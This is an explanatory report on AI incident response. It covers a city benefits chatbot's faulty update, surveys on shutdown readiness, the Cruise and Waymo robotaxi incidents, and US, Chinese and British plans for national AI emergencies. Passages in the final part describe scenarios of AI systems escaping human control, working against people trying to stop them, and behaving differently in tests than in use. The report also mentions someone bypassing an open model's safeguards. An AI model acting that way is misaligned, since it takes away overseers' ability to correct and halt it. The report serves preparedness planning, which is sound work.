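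An assistant with its usual error rate of 1% would fail the return tests about one time in four, which would keep a working service offline for longer. The city can accept that delay, provided staff do not simply repeat the tests until the assistant passes.

Helping the 51 affected residents takes more work than the shutdown. Suppose 32 left a phone number or case number and the other 19 were anonymous. Caseworkers call the 32, help them apply and, if the law allows, date each claim from the first conversation so that nobody loses money because of the delay. The city can only try to reach the other 19 by advertising the mistake and asking the office that pays widows' pensions to put a notice in its next letter. Managers also review every widow's claim that was formally refused since the update, in case a caseworker relied on the assistant's answer.

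The published models are weak on correcting past decisions. San José's template goes from finding the cause to retesting the system and learning lessons without this step, and Brennen's nine topics don't include it. O'Brien and colleagues include "providing remedy to customers", but an AI developer's customer is the city, not the residents who lost money. A public agency should therefore add its own step for correcting past decisions.

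The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding the review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident and looking for weaknesses in the system instead of someone to blame. San José wants the follow-up actions to have due dates. The main part of the city's after-action report might look like this:

| Finding | Change | Responsible, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| The test bank had too few widows' pensions | Match the bank to real claims and update it every quarter | Benefits analyst, 30 days |
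| The developer gave no warning of the update | Require 14 days' notice and 90 days' access to the old version | Procurement manager, 60 days |
| Staff could not contact 19 residents | Offer a callback with every refusal | Privacy officer, 30 days |
| Callers waited 50 minutes on Thursday | Train three more caseworkers for the phones | Duty manager, 45 days |

The first change matters most. With a test bank that matched real claims, the faulty version would have had a 98% chance of failing the test on the day of the update. Catching the fault on that first Monday would have spared nearly all 51. A faster shutdown on Wednesday would have spared hardly anyone, because the assistant was wrongly refusing about one widow every four hours. Shutdown speed would matter more for a system that works faster. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before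 a person sees the first.

### How many organisations are ready

Few organisations publish their incident plans, so the best available evidence comes from polls. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, released early results in March from a worldwide poll of more than 3,400 professionals. Of those polled, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought it would take no more than an hour, and 7% expected it to take longer.

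Only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. A larger share, 32%, expected to stop a system within an hour. Even if that group included all of the 12%, most of it would be relying on a process that was undocumented or not regularly tested. A further 39% did not know whether they had a documented process, according to the full results in ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026).

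Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down* reports that 59% of 681 respondents did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system, and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour.

These figures count individual respondents, so the 56% is not the share of organisations unable to stop their AI. An auditor may not know about a plan that the operations team rehearses every month. But the respondents worked in audit, security, governance and privacy, and many of them would help respond to a serious incident, so a plan they have never heard of probably won't work well. The question about speed also concerned security incidents. Organisations have practised handling those for decades and may be less prepared for malfunctions.

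IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, from an association of privacy professionals, suggests asking employees who has the authority to make the "no-go" decision to pause or stop a system. ISACA asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. The most common answer was the board or executives, at 28%, while 20% did not know. Boards rarely meet at an hour's notice, so even if all its staff gave that answer, an organisation would still need to name someone who can act on the day of an incident.

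ISACA found that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. Such a policy may cover which tools employees can use but not what to do when one fails. In the same survey, 43% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, while 27% had little or no confidence.

### What incident records leave out

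AI incidents are difficult to explain afterwards, even with good logs. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a presentation to NIST's May workshop, points out that failures depend heavily on the setting, the data and the particular model. Updating the data, retraining the model or responding to an earlier incident can introduce a fault. Investigators can also see what a system did without being able to tell why. If a city reported only that "the chatbot gave wrong advice on benefits", the report would be of little use to another city, which would need to know the model version and instructions involved and which residents got the wrong answer.

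Turri compares AI with aviation, where investigators collect reports systematically and cover a flight from loading to disembarkation. Cybersecurity has standard names and identifiers for known vulnerabilities, so two companies can tell when they are dealing with the same one. Turri proposes a mandatory repository under federal oversight to hold first-hand reports that investigators could check.

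She also wants a channel that removes reporters' identities, so that engineers could describe failures without fear for their jobs. The two aims partly conflict, since it is hard to verify an account from someone you cannot question. The repository's staff could resolve this by checking a report and then removing the name before sharing it.

Her remaining proposal is to keep a database of AI systems before anything goes wrong and link incident reports to it. The federal inventories could be a starting point, although they do not cover cities. If the benefits assistant and its model were in such a database, the city's report could alert every other office using the same version. Without the database, those offices would depend on the developer to warn them or on their own caseworkers to find the same mistake.

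## Driverless cars in real emergencies (2021–2026)

AI in general has no mandatory repository of the kind Turri wants, but driverless cars have had something close to one since 2021, because companies that run driverless taxis must report crashes to the federal government. These companies have also had to use their emergency plans in front of police officers, fire crews and passers-by. Two of the hardest tests of those plans came in San Francisco. In October 2023 a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman along the street. In December 2025 a power cut stranded taxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Each company had developed its own driving software, so neither had to wait for an outside supplier to explain what had happened.

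### The federal crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued its Standing General Order on 29 June 2021. Until then, its sources of timely crash reports were limited and varied by manufacturer, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order requires only the manufacturers, developers and operators it names to report crashes. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays alert. A crash counts if the system was running at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end.

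NHTSA relaxed the deadlines in April 2025. The table compares its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) with its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| | 2021 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One calendar day, with an update on the tenth day | Five calendar days |
| What makes a crash serious | A death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, a tow-away, or the involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, except that a vehicle must strike the vulnerable road user, and tow-aways count only for automated driving |
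| Other crashes in automated driving | Monthly report | Monthly report if damage will probably exceed $1,000, or if the car hit a vehicle or object or was the only vehicle involved |
| A month with nothing to report | Company confirms this | No report |
| Maximum fine | $22,992 per violation per day, up to about $115 million | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million |

The deadline runs from the moment a company has "notice" of a crash. A news story or customer complaint counts as notice even if the company has not checked it, and a company that lacks some of the facts must file what it has. This is a good rule for any incident reporting, because a company cannot delay its report by prolonging its investigation.

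NHTSA says the 2025 changes keep the safety benefits and reduce unnecessary work. Dropping the empty monthly reports probably does no harm. The longer deadline is harder to defend for driverless fleets, because every car in a fleet may share the fault that caused the crash, and NHTSA says these fleets can usually report quickly and in detail. The current order runs until April 2028.

The data have two large gaps. Companies need not say how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. The order also defines a crash as a physical impact, so a taxi that stalls in front of a fire engine doesn't count unless it hits something or causes someone else to. NHTSA can investigate such an event, but must learn of it another way. Its public data therefore cannot show how often driverless cars obstruct emergency crews, and any count has to come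 from fire and police departments' own logs.

### The Cruise crash

The fullest account of the Cruise case is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and General Motors. Cruise (2024) filed it with a state regulator in January 2024. The investigators reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but they interviewed none of the officials who said Cruise had kept facts from them.

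At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing at Fifth and Market streets and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car's detection system had not detected her underneath.

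Cruise staff explained the second movement in notes they made the next morning. The company's remote assistance had classed the event as a minor collision, after which the cars were designed to pull over. Pulling over is sensible containment after a scrape because it clears the road, but here it added to the harm, since the car had misjudged what had happened. The car could have continued for up to 100 feet or a whole block, and it stopped sooner only because it detected interference with a tyre.

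Cruise had an incident playbook with named roles and four phases, from mobilising staff to recovery. The company paged employees within 20 minutes and opened a virtual "war room". But at least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff "aborted" the playbook because it was "too manually intensive", and the investigators thought other facts supported this. Staff in the war room soon concentrated on news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the first collision and left out the Nissan.

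News of the dragging spread slowly at first within Cruise. The car's full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's software sent no notification until the rest of the car's data had uploaded at 6:28. An engineering director worked out from other data that the car had moved, and told the war room at 3:45. More than 100 employees had the information before Cruise began briefing officials that morning.

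Soon after midday, the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall record did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. He may have been right, but the cars still could not reliably detect a person underneath them. If the company had already had a rule, such as grounding the fleet whenever a car worsens an injury by moving, the executives would not have had to make the decision during the worst publicity the company had ever had. That evening, managers learned that senior leaders had decided to disband the war room.

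### Who knew about the dragging

Cruise briefed officials in separate meetings on 3 October. Its employees planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself", and answer any questions. The table is based on Quinn Emanuel's findings, except for the account of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which comes from its *Order of Suspension* (2023).

| Audience | What happened on 3 October | What followed |
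|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Cruise played the full video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging | The office asked for nothing more |
| NHTSA | The video kept freezing or going blank, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| DMV and Highway Patrol | The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped | The DMV heard of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October |
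| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Cruise employees say it declined an offer to see the video | It later penalised Cruise for withholding information |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | Cruise employees say they showed the full video and discussed the dragging | None reported |
| Journalists | Cruise showed a clip that left out the dragging, and told some of them that the car had stopped immediately | *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician |

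The DMV's row in the table is disputed. A Cruise spokeswoman told Bloomberg News that the company had shown DMV officials the full video several times, and the DMV stood by its order. Quinn Emanuel could not determine from its forensic review which video the DMV saw, but thought Cruise had at least tried to play the full one. Both sides agree that nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud.

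If Cruise's employees are right, the city's police and firefighters knew about the dragging on the first day. The DMV, which could take the cars off the road, learned this crucial fact from NHTSA about ten days later. After a major cyberattack, a federal coordination group would bring the agencies together, but after this crash each regulator depended on its own meeting with the company.

The written reports were worse than the meetings. NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its form. A paralegal who had not heard about the dragging drafted the one-day report. According to a colleague's notes, the deputy general counsel, who had to approve the report, had called the dragging the "biggest issue" that morning. The report still omitted it. For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news, particularly about the woman's condition. One of them answered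 "Unfortunately no", referring only to her condition. The paralegal told NHTSA that there were no updates, and no lawyer appears to have checked.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* identifies the update of 3 November as the first report to describe the dragging. But NHTSA had received the full video about an hour before Cruise's initial report. After watching it, the agency raised the dragging with Cruise on 13 October and opened an investigation three days later. The video was no help to agencies that did not have it, and it helped NHTSA only after someone there had watched it to the end.

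### How Cruise lost its permits

On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the California DMV suspended both of Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime.

The DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the second movement. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and in November recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to ABC7 News' *Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty after failing to fully report crash* (2024). Engineers could address the safety problem, but no update could resolve whether the DMV could believe what the company told it.

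The CPUC, which regulates paid passenger services, also had authority over Cruise that overlapped with the DMV's. Cruise had publicly said that it "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered the company to show why it should not face sanctions for providing incomplete information and making misleading public comments.

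Three penalties followed in 2024. In June, Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise would pay the CPUC $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In November, it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors will drop the case if it complies.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. This admission does not contradict Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, although the two are in tension. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise, and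 Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) pointed out that the firm was still reviewing documents when it published its findings. Companies also sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial.

The fines came to about $2.1 million and hurt Cruise far less than the loss of its permits. Cruise replaced its senior managers and laid off much of its staff, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business. General Motors cited the cost of expanding and growing competition, so the failure to disclose does not explain the whole collapse, but it probably explains why the crash did the company so much harm. The police had found the Nissan's driver most at fault. If Cruise had described the dragging to everyone on the first morning, it would still have had a dangerous software fault to fix, but its account would have drawn a fair amount of sympathy.

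NHTSA's settlement with Cruise contains a requirement that would be useful well beyond cars. For at least two years, Cruise had to report the measures and thresholds by which it judged its own safety, including any that would require it to reduce its operations. The company had to choose them itself and show them to an outsider, which NIST's framework does not call for. However, NHTSA imposed this requirement only on Cruise, after the harm had occurred.

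### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

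Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but they may request confirmation from company staff when their software is uncertain. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that confirmation requests spiked and formed a backlog. Cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. Axios's *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which would have made it harder for cars to reach staff. It is unclear how many stoppages each problem caused.

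A backlog can grow quickly. In a hypothetical example, ten employees each take a minute per request, so together they can answer 600 an hour. At 300 requests an hour, cars rarely wait long. At 900 an hour, the queue grows by 300 every hour, and a car joining it after two hours would wait an hour. In practice the queue would level off, because cars blocking the road while they wait make no new requests.

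There were enough staff to step in when cars got into difficulty one at a time, but not when the power cut put them all in difficulty at once. Stanford CIS noticed that pictures from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff who treat each car as a separate problem may get one ready to move while another is still blocking it.

The city and Waymo mostly used separate measures to manage the same streets. Police directed traffic by hand, and the Department of Emergency Management advised residents to stay at home. Waymo paused its service, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then began updating the whole fleet's software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

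Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut and the number of dead signals, which is plausible because human drivers were stuck too. But its total of 7,000 successful crossings does not show how many cars stalled or for how long, which a fire chief would need to know. Axios raised the possibility of hundreds of stalled robotaxis after an earthquake, flood or fire, when ambulances and fire engines need the same roads.

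### California's emergency rules

San Francisco had pressed for stricter conditions before either event, asking the CPUC to require driverless cars to meet safety requirements before they expanded in the city (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The state later gave local emergency officials some direct powers under rules that the California DMV announced in 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

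Companies already had to write a plan telling emergency crews how to deal with their cars. The plan must now cover how to remove a car from the road, and companies must support training for the crews, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* also mentions the manual override and the two-minute limit, which are not in the DMV's summary.

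| Situation | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| A firefighter or police officer calls | Answer within 30 seconds |
| Someone has to move or disable a car at the scene | Provide a manual override |
| Local officials close an area electronically | Keep other cars out, and get those inside to leave within two minutes |
| An officer sees a car break a traffic law and issues a notice | Respond within 72 hours |

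The override addresses a problem firefighters had at the Cruise crash. While trying to free the woman, they had to tell Cruise's remote staff several times to disable the car and keep it still. With a working override and some training, they could have kept it still themselves.

The authority to close an area would have helped less in the 2025 power cut. An electronic order has to reach the company, and the company has to reach its cars, which is difficult when mobile networks are down. Cars stuck in traffic also cannot leave within two minutes. The authority suits a single burning building much better than a city-wide emergency, where cars need instructions they can follow without contacting anyone.

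Fines are unlikely to matter much. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* that even a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is what happens as a result. The DMV now has options between a ticket and a suspension. It can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, and the weather in which its cars may drive, according to the trucking news site CDLLife. After a crash like Cruise's, the DMV could keep a company's cars away from crowded streets while engineers worked on the fault.

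### What other AI systems could borrow

Much of what worked in these cases depended on a local physical presence and a permit requirement, which few AI systems have. A driverless taxi company has depots and staff in the city, and a firefighter can stand next to the car, whereas the developer of a language model may be on another continent and reach the public through thousands of deployers. The DMV stopped Cruise's driverless service in California with a letter because the service needed a permit. A city can run a benefits assistant without a permit, so no regulator can stop it by withdrawing one.

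The harm was also easy to see. A Cruise engineer pointed out that anyone could work out that the car had moved by comparing the company's footage with pictures on social media. When an online assistant wrongly turns a widow away, nobody films it, so outsiders would find it much harder to catch an incomplete report. The same difficulty applies to the newer reporting laws for advanced AI models.

Other features would transfer to other AI systems with little change. A reporting form can include a question about what the system did after the first failure and require a signature from someone who attended the incident meetings. A company can send the same written account to every agency, so that no agency depends on a video connection. The notice rule would work as well for chatbots as it does for cars.

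The lesson about fallbacks may be the most useful for a city. The containment plan for the benefits assistant moves five caseworkers to the phones, which is enough if one assistant fails. But if the city had also bought assistants for housing, local taxes and school places from the same developer, a single faulty update could disable all four on the same morning, and each department's plan might depend on the same five people.

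## Plans for a national AI emergency (2024–2026)

A faulty update that disables four assistants in one city could do the same in every other city that buys from the same developer. Each city would see only its own queues. The developer might hear from hundreds of customers at once without knowing whose need was most urgent, and no single agency would be responsible for all the offices, banks and hospitals that used the model. If the remedy were to withdraw the model everywhere, someone would need the power to decide whether the harm it was doing outweighed the harm of losing it.

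Most researchers who have planned for a national AI emergency are mainly concerned about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at great cost or not at all. They also plan for the theft of a powerful model and for the use of such a model to make weapons. They have to work from invented scenarios because no country has had an emergency of this kind.

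### Whom to tell and what to do first

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how US government officials would find out about each of three such scenarios and what they could then do.

In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses its newest model to automate its own research, which speeds up progress about tenfold. The safety team asks for a pause, but the executives refuse because a less careful rival might get ahead. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact, and the company eventually loses control of the system.

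In the theft scenario, a developer stops work on a similar model until it has better safeguards. A foreign state steals the model, probably with an insider's help, and continues the work without the safeguards. In the weapons scenario, a company lets anyone download a model, trusting its safeguards to stop it from answering questions about biological weapons. Within months, someone finds a cheap way to bypass them.

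If a model is stolen or published, a government has few good responses, because it cannot recall the model once other people have copies. Wasil and colleagues therefore concentrate on prevention in both cases. For loss of control, they want the government, within 48 hours, to halt development of the system, secure the model against theft, and bring AI and national security experts together. Their ideas for the following months are openly speculative and include nationalising advanced AI development and seeking a treaty with China.

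A warning has to reach the government, then reach someone senior, and then lead to action. Wasil and colleagues found gaps at every stage.

| Stage | What could go wrong | What they ask the government to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An engineer notices a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test, and the company need not report it | Interview developers' staff regularly; place inspectors inside companies, as nuclear regulators do; run a hotline |
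| Escalation | A junior official doesn't know whom to tell, or a senior one doesn't see the danger | Set up an AI emergency office; brief officials; write down what activates a plan |
| Response | Agencies have not agreed who does what | Write plans with contact details; hold drills; assign responsibilities; arrange fast communication with other countries |
| Prevention | Someone steals the model | Require strong security before a company builds such a model |

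The detection gap has since widened at the federal level. In 2024, developers of the most powerful models had to give the government their safety test results, but that requirement ended when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order.

The hotline is probably the cheapest item in the table. Wasil and colleagues suggest adding trained staff to lines that CISA, the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security already run. The hotline would also meet the need for known contacts, which became clear during CISA's first AI exercise that same summer. The emergency office would be more ambitious. Modeled on the White House office for pandemic preparedness, it would forecast dangerous capabilities, write the plans and alert the president's advisers.

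### Thresholds and legal powers

A year later, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined loss of control alone in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND. They found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing the danger and did not agree on its warning signs. Developers did much of the testing themselves, with limited outside checks, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

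They ask more of developers than Wasil and colleagues do. Developers should write escalation procedures, rehearse them, and prepare containment measures they can apply quickly. Governments should agree with developers on a definition and detection criteria, track large computing resources, protect employees who raise concerns, and consider making incident reports compulsory.

Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, which may be the most serious gap. Without a threshold, government officials would argue over whether to act, as Cruise's executives did over whether to ground their cars, but with far more at stake.

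Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, addressed an administration that favoured innovation over regulation. Their report, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published in November 2025, argues that preparation protects innovation, because a badly handled disaster could set AI back as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. They want the federal government to build three capacities:

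- **Situational awareness** means knowing what the newest systems can do. They ask Congress to protect whistleblowers and to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre at NIST, at $59.2 million a year. That would pay for 100 staff. Congress had allotted its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024.
- **Policy agility** means being able to change the rules quickly. They ask the White House to form a working group that would list the government's legal options for each kind of emergency and report to Congress, at first every quarter.
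- **Incident response** means containing the damage and learning from it. They ask CISA to rehearse with AI companies and to involve them in updating its procedures, and they ask the government to discuss response practices with other countries, including China.

A president who wanted to halt a dangerous system within 48 hours would need a law that allowed it. Egan and colleagues reviewed the main legal options.

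| Power | What it allows | Its limit in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | The president can activate more than 130 powers in other laws | It grants no new power itself |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president can block or regulate international transactions | The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad |
| Defense Production Act | The president can direct domestic industry | Its key powers had expired as of 1 November 2025 |
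| CISA emergency directives | CISA can make civilian agencies act within hours or days | They do not bind private companies, except those running systems for the government |
| "Good cause" rulemaking | An agency can skip the usual public comment | The agency still needs authority over the subject |

The gap would be widest if an American company's model got out of control in an American data centre. The threat would be domestic, CISA could not order the company to stop, and the president would have to find a suitable power among the 130. The company might well cooperate, but in the loss-of-control scenario the executives refuse to slow down even when their own safety team asks them to.

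Egan and colleagues also propose an AI Security Review Board, with full-time members and the power to demand evidence, to investigate incidents afterwards. It would replace a weaker model, the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose part-time members could not compel companies to give evidence and completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed them in early 2025. One of those investigations shows why an outside check is useful. After Chinese state-backed hackers broke into US government email in 2023, Microsoft published a mistaken account of the cause. The Cyber Safety Review Board later blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at the company.

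### Grades of loss of control

In ordinary usage, "loss of control" could describe anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to the end of human civilisation. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the definitions in use and found no consensus. A Senate bill, for example, includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which many chatbots have done. RAND's definition requires a failure of human oversight with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

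Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research rated 12 published scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A market crash that lasts ten minutes, for example, may be severe but hardly persistent. They derived three grades from the pattern and describe the boundaries as approximate.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, under which regaining control must be either "extremely costly" or "impossible". If it would be extremely costly, a government can plan to contain the system, remove the threat and recover. If it would be impossible, a response plan is useless, because every response fails by definition. The only useful work then is what Gruetzemacher calls resilience, which means making infrastructure and institutions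 robust enough beforehand that people could regain control, even if doing so were extremely costly.

The table combines the three grades with Gruetzemacher's distinction.

| Grade | Severity | Persistence | What a government can prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the level of a national event | Fairly easy to stop | Ordinary incident response |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Hard to stop, perhaps very costly, but possible | Containment, removal of the threat, recovery |
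| Strict loss of control | As severe as possible, such as human extinction | Permanent | Resilience, before it happens |

The match is imperfect because Gruetzemacher counts control as impossible to regain in some futures where humanity survives but never governs itself again, whereas Stix and colleagues reserve the strict grade for the most extreme outcomes. The city's error over widows' pensions would be a deviation at most, since the duty manager could switch the assistant off at any time.

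Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Circuit breakers are suited to accidents because they act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. Against an adversarial system, officials should take deliberate steps of rising severity, each requiring higher authority, and keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

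The possible measures fall into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt no more than a single data centre, and a developer can often carry them out alone. Class 1 measures restrict computing, networks or robots more widely and need government coordination. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity, and would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 for when humanity was about to lose control over its own future.

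Whether an emergency circuit breaker for data centres is worth having can depend on how often it gives false alarms. Suppose each shutdown of a group of data centres costs $5 billion, and a real emergency happens once in 50 years and would cost $500 billion. The breaker catches 90% of emergencies and prevents the whole loss in those cases. With one false alarm a year, about one alarm in 57 is real, and the average shutdown prevents $8.8 billion in losses, which is more than it costs. With a false alarm every month, about one alarm in 670 is real, and the average shutdown prevents only $0.75 billion in losses, far less than the $5 billion it costs.

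Engineers could make the second breaker worthwhile by making it less sensitive, at the risk of missing a real emergency, or the country could make shutdowns cheaper. If hospitals, shops and banks could work offline well enough to reduce the cost to $500 million, the breaker would pay for itself even at its current sensitivity. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are also more likely to authorise a shutdown in time if they know the country can withstand it.

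The grades are more useful to planners than to an official in the first hour of an incident, who could not know whether control was difficult or impossible to regain. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework and accepts that high confidence may take time to reach, although Class 2 measures depend on it.

### What the US AI Action Plan delivered

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made AI incident response federal policy. It called for adding AI to existing response doctrine in government and business, to minimize disruption to critical services if AI systems fail. Three of its recommendations concern how to organize the response.

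| Recommendation | Who was to act | Progress by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Include AI in response standards and in the skills and equipment of response teams, such as portable "fly-away kits" | NIST, including CAISI, with industry | Still being planned |
| Add AI to CISA's playbooks for cyber incidents and vulnerabilities | CISA and other agencies | Not finished by November 2025; no clear sign of completion since |
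| Create an information-sharing centre for AI security, the AI-ISAC | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the national cyber director's office | Draft memo under review in February 2026, with no timetable |

NIST had got as far as a workshop in May 2026, at which Raunak and Cihon presented two planned workstreams.

CISA's playbooks in the table are its procedures for federal agencies, separate from the AI playbook it published for companies in January 2025. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* explains that the update should make each agency's security chief coordinate with its AI and privacy officials and with CAISI, and that agencies would then revise their own versions. This change is modest but useful, because a security chief may hear of an AI failure before anyone else and still be the person least able to explain it. Egan and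 colleagues want the update to include a working definition of an AI incident that covers failures as well as attacks.

The information-sharing centre would be the first to serve a technology instead of an industry. CISA's Nick Andersen told reporters on 3 February 2026 that the plan for it was still circulating among agencies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He wanted to settle the design before launch so that companies would not feel they needed to set up a rival group. That aim is reasonable, but the proposal was already more than six months old, and Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quoted him describing the latest progress as an "ongoing policy dialogue".

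Incident response was a small part of the AI Action Plan, which made 103 recommendations. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) credits agencies with many requests for information, model evaluations, new standards and executive actions in the first year. However, Whitford and Dress (2026) judged in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had departed from the plan.

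Even if fully delivered, the three recommendations would have left out most of what the researchers wanted, because none of them creates an emergency office, a threshold for action or a power to halt a system. Outside groups kept pressing for more. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that urged the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. The White House did not announce a task force on AI security until October 2026 (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

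### China and the United Kingdom

China has put AI into the emergency system it uses for other disasters. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should establish early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI risks.

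China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In September 2025, the national standards committee TC260 issued a guide that applies these phases to generative AI. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guide, companies that provide AI services should prepare for incidents, monitor continuously, act quickly and assess their own response afterwards.

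This gave China a common procedure for several kinds of AI incident while the United States was still trying to write one. China names AI in its list of hazards, but Zhang and colleagues find that its rules deal mainly with harmful content and security, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. They want regulators to make developers test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safeguards that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. They compare this to building codes that require fire resistance, as opposed to fire escapes. Their proposal might prevent some emergencies, but it would do much less to improve rescue and recovery.

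Britain's broadest emergency powers are in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can use it to make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or in a war or terrorist attack that threatens national security. They can use the regulations to requisition property and restrict movement, so they could probably close a data centre. The regulations lapse within 30 days, need Parliament's approval, and are available only where existing law might not be enough. The government did not use these powers even in the Covid-19 pandemic, relying on other legislation.

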